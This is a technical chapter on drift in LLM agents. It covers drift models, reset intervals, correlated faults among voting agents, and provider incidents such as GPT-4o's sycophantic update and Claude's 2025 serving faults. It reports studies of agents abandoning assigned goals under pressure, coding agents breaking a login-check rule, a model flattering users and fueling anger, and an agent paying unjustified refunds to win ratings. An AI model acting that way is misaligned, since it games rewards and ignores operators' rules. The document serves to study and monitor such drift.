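When an agent loses a rule in compaction, the operator can find the moment of change in a log. In a long conversation, an agent's behavior can also shift slightly at every turn, without any single event that explains the change. A stochastic drift model describes these shifts as a random process with a stated trend, some noise and, in some versions, a pull back toward a resting level. An operator can use the model to calculate what fraction of agents will probably exceed the tolerance after a given number of sessions, and then choose a reset interval and a plausible f. The accuracy of the calculation depends on how closely the process matches the agents' actual behavior.

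### Divergence measured turn by turn

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures how far one language model's behavior departs from another's during a conversation. At each turn, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the probabilities that the two models assign to what comes next. The divergence is zero if the probabilities match exactly, and it grows as the tested model favors words to which the reference model assigns low probability. The reference model is GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation history.

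In one task, the models repeatedly rewrote a passage in three bullet points, with a formal academic tone and a word limit. Each new turn also asked for something that conflicted with these rules, such as a personal anecdote. In a published example with a limit of 130 words, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words at the first turn, then 170 and 160. After a reminder of the rules, it wrote 125. A second task used τ-bench, which simulates conversations with a shop and an airline. The tested model played a customer who had to stick to a given goal.

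Many people expect divergence to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues found that it moved up and down around a fairly constant level, and they proposed this description:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

Here D(t) is the divergence at turn t, g is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, and the correction is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence keeps returning to a resting level, where the expected change is zero. To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line relating each change to the divergence just before it, change = a + b × D(t). The estimate is the point where the line crosses zero, D = −a ÷ b.

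| Model | Resting level without reminders | Resting level with reminders | Slope b without reminders | Slope b with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70B model rose slightly. The τ-bench results are better evidence that reminders help. In those tests, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent for all three models. Another language model rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

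Reminding an agent of a rule, like re-inserting the rule after compaction, doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models that revised a research proposal over several turns under pressure to improve it. Depending on the model, between 8 and 93 percent of these runs ended with a proposal that broke a rule the model had just restated correctly.

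### What eight turns can establish

The negative slopes, which are the main evidence for a pull back toward a resting level, would appear even without one. Suppose the divergence at each turn is 15 plus independent noise. After an unusually high turn, the next one will probably be lower, because most turns are lower. In a long record, the slope would be −1, and the line would account for half of the variance in the changes. Five of the six slopes in the table lie between −0.96 and −1.43, and three of the six lines account for between 49 and 54 percent of the variance.

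Most of these results are therefore consistent with a divergence that varies around a constant, with nothing carried over from one turn to the next. That would still be good news, since it means no growth over eight turns. But operators need to know how quickly an agent that has drifted a long way would return, and such results don't show that.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out drift that never returns to a resting level. They give only seven changes from which to fit each line, and any short stretch of a wandering process lies partly above and partly below its own average, so it seems to be returning to that average. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* warns that without a baseline for ordinary variation, one cannot tell whether an intervention reduced drift or the measurement captured noise. For the 8B model with reminders, the typical scatter around the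 line was 4.2 units, more than the 2.8-unit fall in its resting level.

The fitted line also implies that the process never settles at its resting level of 17.6. With a slope of −2.44, an agent 1 unit above that level falls by 2.44 units on average and lands 1.44 below it. The next step takes it 2.1 units above, and the swings continue to grow. The reminders may have caused some of these swings, because the line was fitted without accounting for when they came.

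GPT-4.1, the reference model, read the same conversation as the tested model, so the divergence would not show a shift that moved both in the same direction. Much of the measured level probably reflects a permanent difference between the two models, because a Llama model that never changed would still choose different words from GPT-4.1. To check whether a deployed agent has moved away from its approved behavior, an operator would do better to compare it with a fresh copy of itself. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that a different reference could give different estimates.

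Drift can be stable and still be too high. Without reminders, the simulated customers in τ-bench averaged less than 3 out of 5 for keeping to their goals. If an operator required a 4, the typical agent would count as faulty throughout, with or without reminders, even though its drift was bounded.

### Leveling off or speeding up

Longer records somewhat support the idea that drift levels off. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied a conversation at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. A model typically answered that it had no preferences when meaningless filler text replaced the session, but after hours of real work it might name Python.

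In one session of 9,643 agent steps, answers scored 0.72 points lower, on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behavior, than answers given after equally long filler text. The gap was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterward. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. The test questions mostly measure how a model talks about itself, which may have little to do with whether it follows a spending limit. *AMEL* (2026) found a similarly flat curve for a different effect. When models were given a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" judgments, it biased their next judgment about as strongly after 5 turns as after 50.

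Rath describes the opposite pattern, in which drift speeds up. The stability index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions during the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from live agents, so they are not evidence that drift speeds up in deployed agents. Rath also leaves open whether drifting systems eventually settle at a new level.

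Rath's suggested mechanism is still plausible. An agent's outputs become part of its later inputs, so a small bias can reinforce itself. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, similarly argues that inferences stay in the context and shape later ones, but offers no measurements.

Records of real runs show some reinforcement of this kind. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed about 7,000 attempts by 22 models at tasks that required tools. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in most of the successful attempts. After a call to a tool outside this set, the chance that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points. If each call depended only on the one before it, this effect would shrink to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three, so it is compatible with a pull back toward normal behavior.

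But Lee also compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, and found no clear difference in tool use until three-quarters of the way through. Drift may therefore build up in a way that can't be explained by how each call affects the next, although differences may also have been slow to appear because the comparison used all the tools called so far. Lee estimates that restarting the third of attempts that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

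### Agents under pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in agents' actions rather than their statements. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with an assigned goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pressed it toward a competing goal, such as maximizing profit. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of available money that went into stocks suited to the assigned goal. If the share was 80 percent without the pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

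With a plain instruction to maximize profit, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models. A more forceful instruction almost eliminated the drift, but it was less effective when the agents had to pursue the other goal first and then switch back. In that test, every model drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

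Context length does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one equally long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsensical answers, drift increased with the number of examples. They treat this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. If so, the number of sessions since a reset is only a proxy for what has accumulated in the context.

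*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps. The paper then had them continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. This tests for a pull back more directly than the regression does, because it starts an agent far from its usual behavior and shows whether it returns. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away from it, even though neither had drifted when it started from a clean history. Agents like these may have two resting levels, one near zero and one far above the tolerance, and approach one or the other depending on where they start.

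In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to follow a rule through 12 tasks while comments in the code argued against it. One rule told them to save time by relying on an earlier login check. GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it. Each condition had only ten runs, and the rising average could come from individual runs changing suddenly at different times, as it did with compaction.

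Across these studies, drift increases steadily in some agents, levels off in others and never begins in still others. No single process is likely to describe them all, so an operator has to find out which process fits a particular agent.

### Three processes and their reset intervals

Suppose an operator measures one kind of drift, such as an agent becoming too ready to approve payments, and sets the tolerance at L. A reset returns the measurement to zero, and t is the number of sessions since the last reset. Let Q(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean, so Q(2) is about 2.3 percent.

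With a steady trend, drift rises by m per session, and each measurement also contains separate noise with standard deviation s. The average after t sessions is m × t, so the chance of being over the tolerance is

Q((L − m × t) ÷ s)

The Patriot missile system's clock error had practically no noise. When drift is noisy, the chance that it has passed the limit L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly toward 100 percent. To keep that chance at or below 2.3 percent, the operator must reset the agent by session (L − 2s) ÷ m, where m is the average drift per session and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

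A random walk has no trend, but each session adds a random step to whatever has already built up. The steps partly cancel, so after t sessions the standard deviation is s × √t, and the chance of being over is

Q(L ÷ (s × √t))

This share rises slowly toward 50 percent. The reset interval that keeps it to 2.3 percent is (L ÷ 2s)², so doubling the tolerance makes the interval four times as long. The formula gives the share of agents over the tolerance at a given moment. The share that have exceeded it at some point since the reset is roughly twice as large and eventually approaches 100 percent. The larger share is the relevant one if a single bad payment does lasting harm.

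A process with a pull back moves toward a resting level R. Each session keeps a fraction k of the current distance from R and adds new noise:

D(t+1) = R + k × (D(t) − R) + noise

This is Dongre and colleagues' recurrence with a linear g and k = 1 + b. After a reset, the average is R × (1 − kᵗ) and the variance is s² × (1 − k²ᵗ) ÷ (1 − k²). Both level off, so the chance of exceeding the tolerance levels off too.

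The table uses a tolerance of 9 and noise of 1 for all three. The trend is 0.35 per session, the resting level is 5 and k is 0.9.

| Sessions since reset | Steady trend | Random walk | Pull back to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 80 | Almost 100% | 15.7% | 4.1% |

After 20 sessions, nearly the same share of agents is over the tolerance under all three processes. An operator who recorded only whether agents passed or failed could not tell the processes apart, yet 20 sessions later practically every agent is faulty under one process and fewer than one in 25 under another. Recording the amount of drift is more informative, because the average at session 20 is 7 for the trend, 0 for the random walk and 4.4 for the process with a pull back.

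The value of resets therefore depends on the type of drift. Under a steady trend, missing one can be disastrous. When agents are pulled back toward a resting level, a reset every ten sessions keeps the share below 0.4 percent, but a reset every 80 sessions achieves little because the agents spend most of each cycle close to that level. If drift accelerated as it does in Rath's simulation, early resets would be especially valuable because each would return the agent to the stage where drift is slow.

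Drift that settles around a level above the tolerance looks stable but is still a failure. If the resting level in the example were 10 instead of 5, about two-thirds of the agents would be over the tolerance in the long run. Resetting them every five sessions would keep that share at or below 0.4 percent, because each reset would come before the agents got near their resting level.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a continuous version of this process, with a resting level of α ÷ γ, where α is the natural rate of drift and γ is the strength of the correction. It recommends making γ larger than α, which keeps expected drift below 1, the highest possible value on its scale. An α of 0.08 and a γ of 0.1 meet this condition, but they give a resting level of 0.8, which few operators would accept.

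### Seven agents with shared noise

In the long run, an agent with a resting level of 5 and a k of 0.9 has a variance of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or 5.26, and a standard deviation of 2.29. The tolerance of 9 is 1.74 standard deviations above the resting level, so the agent exceeds it about 4 percent of the time. If seven such agents drift independently, the expected number over the tolerance is 0.28. Three or more are over it together about 0.2 percent of the time, so a fault bound of f = 2 looks comfortable.

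Now suppose that half of each agent's variance comes from something that affects all seven, such as a shared set of documents. Each agent's drift is then the resting level plus a shared part and a separate part, each with a standard deviation of 1.62. Each agent is still over the tolerance 4 percent of the time. But when the shared part is two standard deviations above its average, it raises every agent's expected drift by 3.24, to 8.24. Each agent then has a 32 percent chance of crossing the tolerance, because its separate part needs to add just 0.76.

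| | Independent noise | Half the variance shared | Half shared, during a shared shock of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents over the tolerance | 4% | 4% | 32% |
| Chance that three or more of seven are over | 0.2% | 2.8% | 40% |

Sharing half the variance makes the group about 13 times as likely to exceed f, although no individual agent has become less reliable. Tests of single agents would therefore not reveal the problem. With a k of 0.9, the shock takes about seven sessions to halve, so the group may stay close to the limit for some time.

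Several findings suggest that drift is partly correlated across agents. In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), coding and how-to questions kept models in their usual persona, while emotionally charged messages reliably drew them away from it. Agents that receive similar messages may therefore drift together. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each tool-using task four times and found that tasks that caused drift at least once did so in roughly 83 to 86 percent of runs. Independent noise in each run would not normally produce such repetition, so seven agents given the same difficult task may well all drift on it.

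Agents can also cause one another to drift. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents opposing views on a contested policy. In the five models they tested without discussion, every agent kept to its side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the issue, groups running gpt-4.1 stayed divided, while those running gpt-5.6-sol or claude-opus-5 gave up their separate positions. An operator who measured each agent alone would have found no drift. The share of one-half in the example is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure the real share in a working group.

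### Estimates without a guarantee

With a well-fitted model, an operator can estimate what share of agents will be faulty and how a shorter reset interval or a reminder would change it. For example, a reminder that lowered the resting level from 5 to 4 would reduce the share of agents over the tolerance from 4.1 to 1.5 percent. Dividing the tolerance by a drift rate cannot provide these estimates for agents that drift irregularly.

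The answers are sensitive to quantities that are hard to estimate. If k is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the long-run share rises from 4.1 to 10.6 percent, and an eight-turn conversation is too short to distinguish the two values. Estimates from short records also tend to overstate the pull back, which makes the agents look safer than they are.

The 4 percent figure also assumes that the noise is normally distributed. For an agent with the same average and variance but an unknown distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it is over the tolerance no more than 25 percent of the time. A strict limit on the noise would allow a firm guarantee, but only at a high tolerance. If no session could add or subtract more than 1, the drift could still build up to 10 units above the resting level, so only a tolerance of 15 would be completely safe.

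None of the three processes includes sudden jumps, either. The customer service agent that learned to pay unjustified refunds was stable for 50 rounds, and a model fitted to those rounds would have predicted continued stability. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied how long models stay consistent when users challenge their answers, found that abrupt changes in a conversation were far more dangerous than gradual ones, and that the risk of failure varied over time.

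More data of the same kind may not help. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, each of three agents succeeds 60 percent of the time, and any two both succeed 46.5 percent of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to these figures puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2 percent, but a different pattern of failures with the same figures for single agents and pairs gives 33.0 percent. If that second pattern is the real one, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2 percent as the data grow and eventually excludes the true value. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the fitted model overestimates success in this way, and the operator can't detect the error from the interval.

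The mobile adversary model has a more basic difficulty, because Sousa and colleagues require the recovery cycle to be shorter than the shortest time in which f + 1 nodes could fail. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so three agents could cross the tolerance in a single session, however unlikely that is. No reset schedule can guarantee that the requirement is met, so the operator can claim only that, for some percentage of the time, no more than f agents will be past the tolerance.

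The operator can check that percentage by measuring all seven agents in the example in each session and counting how often they exceed f. In 500 sessions, this should happen about once if the agents' noise is independent and about 14 times if half the variance is shared. Because drift persists from one session to the next, those 14 sessions might belong to only a few separate episodes, so a reliable comparison would need a much longer record.

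## Changes on the provider's side: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025

A drift model fitted to an agent's past behavior assumes that the underlying language model stays the same, and most operators don't control that. Their agents send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can change the model, or the software that runs it, without announcing it. The agents may then behave differently even though their memory, context and instructions are the same. Both companies have published detailed accounts of changes that went wrong.

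### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more responses like the ones that scored well. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and of fresher data.

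Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The customer service agent that gave refunds to get high ratings had responded to much the same incentive.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

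OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday.

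OpenAI's reports don't include the number of people who received the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes people who used a different model or didn't use ChatGPT during those five days.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Claude's responses got worse in August 2025, although Anthropic had not retrained its models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the surrounding software.

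The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 were routed to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of 1 million tokens, and the responses were worse. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

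On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The error affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

An attempted repair exposed the remaining fault. To choose each token, Claude ranks the possible next tokens by probability, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but a workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the error. In late August, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem that had required it. In Skeel's account of the Patriot,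 a partial correction similarly stopped two errors from canceling. With Claude's fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

The first complaints about Claude, in early August, looked like the usual variation in user feedback. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had opened an incident the week before. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, it reported root causes for all the known problems.

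Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test task. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the live servers, where the routing fault was. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

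### All the agents at once or a changing few

Suppose the seven agents voting on payments had all run on GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. All seven would have switched to the changed model within two days. If each had switched at a random time during those two days, the third would have switched after about 18 hours on average, well before OpenAI recognized the problem. If OpenAI had switched whole accounts at a time, and all seven agents belonged to one account, they would have switched together.

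Whether all seven agents would count as faulty depends on the tolerance. An agent too eager to please might approve a payment because a customer insists, yet still check an invoice number correctly. If the change mattered for payments, all seven agents would be faulty, which exceeds the fault bound f = 2. Clearing their memories would not help, since each agent would restart with the same altered model.

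The routing fault looks more like a mobile adversary because it affected a changing minority of requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a wrong server that had handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. An agent would therefore tend to stay impaired for a whole conversation, much as a processor in Ostrovsky and Yung's model stays corrupt until the adversary leaves it.

In the table, every misrouted request counts as a fault, and the seven agents are independent. Both are simplifications, because a lower-quality response may still contain the right vote, and agents on the same account may share a route.

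| Period over which faults count | Chance that one agent is affected | Chance that three or more of seven are affected |
|---|---|---|
| A single vote in early August | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| A single vote in the worst hour | 16% | 9% |
| The whole incident, at the rate for Claude Code users | 30% | 35% |

The last row is higher because the fault can affect more agents over a longer period. The longer period applies if peers store what the agent wrote and act on it later.

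The fault resembled a mobile adversary except in the size of the minority it affected. Ostrovsky and Yung's adversary can never use more than its fixed number of pebbles, but nothing in the routing system limited the share of misrouted requests, and one ordinary change raised it twentyfold. An operator who had measured the fault in early August would have had good evidence for f = 2 and no reason to expect that evidence to become outdated on 29 August.

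The error in ranking tokens could also make an agent send conflicting answers to different peers, as faulty participants can in the theorems. A drifting agent usually gives all its peers the same wrong answer, but this error could corrupt one response and leave the next intact. If an agent generated a separate message for each peer, it could approve a payment in one and reject it in another. An operator can reduce that risk by having the agent write its vote once and using ordinary software to copy it to every peer.

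### How long a small change takes to show

Arithmetic partly explains why detection is slow. The cumulative-sum test, a standard method in quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Each observation adds to the total if it fits the changed behavior better than the normal behavior, and subtracts from it otherwise. The total never goes below zero, so a long healthy period can't offset evidence of a later fault. The test raises an alarm when the total crosses a fixed threshold.

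For normally distributed data, let x be an observation measured in standard deviations above the usual average, and let d be the upward shift that the test looks for. The new total is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + d × x − d² ÷ 2)

Before the change, an observation subtracts d² ÷ 2 on average. Afterward it adds the same amount, which is the information per observation. Placing the line at the natural logarithm of A makes the average interval between false alarms at least A observations. The expected delay after a change is therefore roughly

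delay = ln(A) ÷ (d² ÷ 2)

With a false-alarm interval of 10,000, ln(A) is 9.21.

| Shift in standard deviations | Information per observation | Expected delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 |

The detection delay depends mostly on the size of the shift. A shift one-fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, whereas making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. When false alarms have to be rare, no other test can detect a change that comes at an unknown time much sooner.

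A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect because it barely changes average quality. Suppose misrouted responses score one standard deviation below normal on some measure of quality. If 0.8 percent of responses are misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 standard deviations, and detecting the drop takes about 288,000 scored responses. If 16 percent are misrouted, it takes about 720. The load-balancing change made the fault 20 times as common, so on these assumptions detecting it would take 1/400 as many responses.

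A separate test for each group of servers would avoid the dilution. The misconfigured servers would show the full shift of one standard deviation, so about 18 of their responses would be enough. Because they handle 0.8 percent of traffic, collecting those 18 would take roughly 2,300 scored responses overall. Splitting the responses this way does not increase the total number of false alarms, because each test covers fewer observations. But the engineers need to guess that the type of server matters, and every other way of dividing the traffic adds another set of tests and false alarms.

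A measure aimed at one symptom can detect a fault even faster. Suppose that Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in a million and a fault raises this to one in a thousand. Two such answers would almost always trigger the alarm, which would take about 2,000 responses on average. If a general quality score fell by one standard deviation in only those answers, detecting the fault would take more than 18 million responses. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which should catch that fault if it recurs but not the other two.

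These delays apply only if the test measures the right kind of change. If a measure does not respond to the fault, each observation provides no information, and collecting more data will not help. OpenAI's standard evaluations were roughly this insensitive to sycophancy. The user trial was worse, because a model that flatters people may earn better ratings from them. A test can also miss shifts smaller than the one it is designed to detect. If it is set for a shift of half a standard deviation and the true shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, its running score falls by 0.075 per observation on average, so it will rarely raise an alarm except by chance.

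### Detection delay and the window of vulnerability

Castro and Liskov's window of vulnerability includes the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery. If recovery starts only after an alarm, that time includes the detection delay, any diagnosis and the repair. Suppose an operator gives each of the seven agents ten scored test tasks a day, and a change shifts the scores by the stated amount.

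| What changes | Expected delay testing one changed agent | Expected delay testing the average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, by half a standard deviation | 7 days | 52 days |
| All seven, by half a standard deviation | 7 days | 1 day |
| All seven, by a tenth | 184 days | 26 days |

A provider's update is therefore easier to detect than an isolated drift of the same size, because the operator can combine evidence from all seven agents. But the update exceeds the fault bound at once, while the isolated drift stays within it. An operator would want to run both kinds of test.

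The delay is also an average, with no firm maximum. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay averages 74 observations with a standard deviation of roughly 34, so an unlucky operator might easily wait for 110. The proofs for proactive recovery require a maximum time, but this kind of test can supply only a time that is rarely exceeded.

Diagnosis explains much of the difference between the two companies' repair times. OpenAI had one obvious possible cause and a complete earlier version of the model to restore. It switched back before investigating the cause, so the episode ended in about five days. Anthropic had several changes in progress on three types of hardware and did not know which to reverse. It undid the change to token ranking for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but not for Opus 3 until 12 September, after user reports about that model fitted the same pattern. It also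 undid the change for Sonnet 4, although it had not managed to reproduce the fault there, a step consistent with the logic of proactive recovery.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints to three changes in products built around Claude. The API was unaffected, so none of the changes would have affected an agent built directly on it.

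| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep responses short | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic deliberately chose the lower reasoning setting and reversed it after users objected. The repeated deletion of old reasoning was accidental. Engineers meant to clear it once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. As with compaction, the fault affected the model's context and left its weights unchanged.

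That bug got through human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding its cause took more than a week. Because the three changes affected different groups of users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, as in 2025. InfoQ (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product caught any of the three.

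Several weeks of internal testing showed no visible drop in quality from the instruction to write less. A broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. If that meant solving 67 percent of tasks instead of 70, a cumulative-sum test would need about 4,400 attempts to detect it, so a careful team running a few hundred could easily miss it.

OpenAI's status page showed that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users in May 2026. According to Pingoru's copy of the entries, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), OpenAI applied a mitigation about eight hours after it announced an investigation and declared the problem resolved a day later. The entries don't show when the problem began, so the eight hours can't be compared with Anthropic's 38 days.

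OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change, in which several generations of the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, but no evaluation failed. The increase was clearer after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per answer was about 78 times higher than in other answers, a difference that the overall average again concealed.

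The training reward for the Nerdy personality had favored answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training material. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. These mentions do little harm, but a less visible habit could spread in the same way. An operator who compared each new model only with the previous one might approve every change. Also comparing each new model with a fixed reference would show the total change.

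### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the provider or operator applies a change to a small group first, watches for problems, and then extends it to more. This resembles Castro and Liskov's rule that no more than f replicas may recover at once. The third of the seven agents changes only after the operator has had time to examine the first two.

Each stage has to last long enough for the operator to detect a change. Suppose the operator moves one of the seven agents to a new model each week, gives each agent ten scored tasks a day, and pools the evidence from all the moved agents. If the new model shifts scores by half a standard deviation, the alarm should come early in the second week, when two agents have changed. The operator then has several days to move them back before the third agent changes, which would keep the group within its bound of f = 2. If the shift is a tenth of a standard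 deviation, the alarm comes on about day 47. By then all seven agents have been on the new model for five days, and the group has been over its bound for 33 days.

A shift of a tenth may be small enough to ignore, in which case those agents are still within tolerance. But an average can move by a tenth because behavior has changed completely in a few important cases. The operator should therefore base the length of a stage on tests of the behavior that the vote depends on, such as refusing payments over the limit.

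Updating one agent at a time also leaves part of the fault bound available for other faults. If two agents receive a bad update together and a third has drifted because of its memory, the group exceeds its bound even though the rollout followed the rule.

Providers already stage their releases to some extent. Anthropic normally tries changes on small "canary" groups before a wider release, and OpenAI's user trial served a similar purpose, but neither caught these faults. A small first group limits the damage only if someone measures the right behavior in it under the right conditions. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so testers who always started new sessions would not have seen it.

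The GPT-4o rollout also finished two days before OpenAI recognized the problem. If OpenAI had spread the rollout evenly over 15 days and still recognized the problem after three, about 20 percent of users would have had the new version. With random assignment, about 15 percent of seven-agent groups would then have had three or more agents on the new version, instead of all groups. But fewer affected users would also have sent fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to recognize the problem.

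Both companies have since promised changes along these lines. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the quality of Claude's work, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues. It also said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

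### Rollback as recovery

Returning to the previous version is the provider's equivalent of a reset. It is quick if that version is still available, but not instant. OpenAI spread it over about a day to keep the service stable, and changed the system prompt in the meantime as a partial repair. If seven agents had returned to the old version at random times during that day, it would have taken about 15 hours on average for the number still on the bad version to fall to two.

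An operator depends on the provider for this unless the provider offers fixed versions of its models. An operator who uses a fixed version can choose when to adopt an update, roll it out in stages and reverse it without waiting for anyone. But a fixed version would not have prevented Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because the models had not changed. The operator's main protection against faults in the provider's software is to keep running the test tasks on the live service, even when no update is due.

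Rollback also leaves in place what the agents wrote while the fault was active. After five days on a sycophantic model, a payment agent might have notes recording that a certain customer's requests are always acceptable. The restored model would read those notes and might act on them. OpenAI found cases where memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. The operator would therefore need to mark or remove memories from the affected period, and could do that only if each entry records which model version wrote it and when.

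## Correlated errors among agents built on one model

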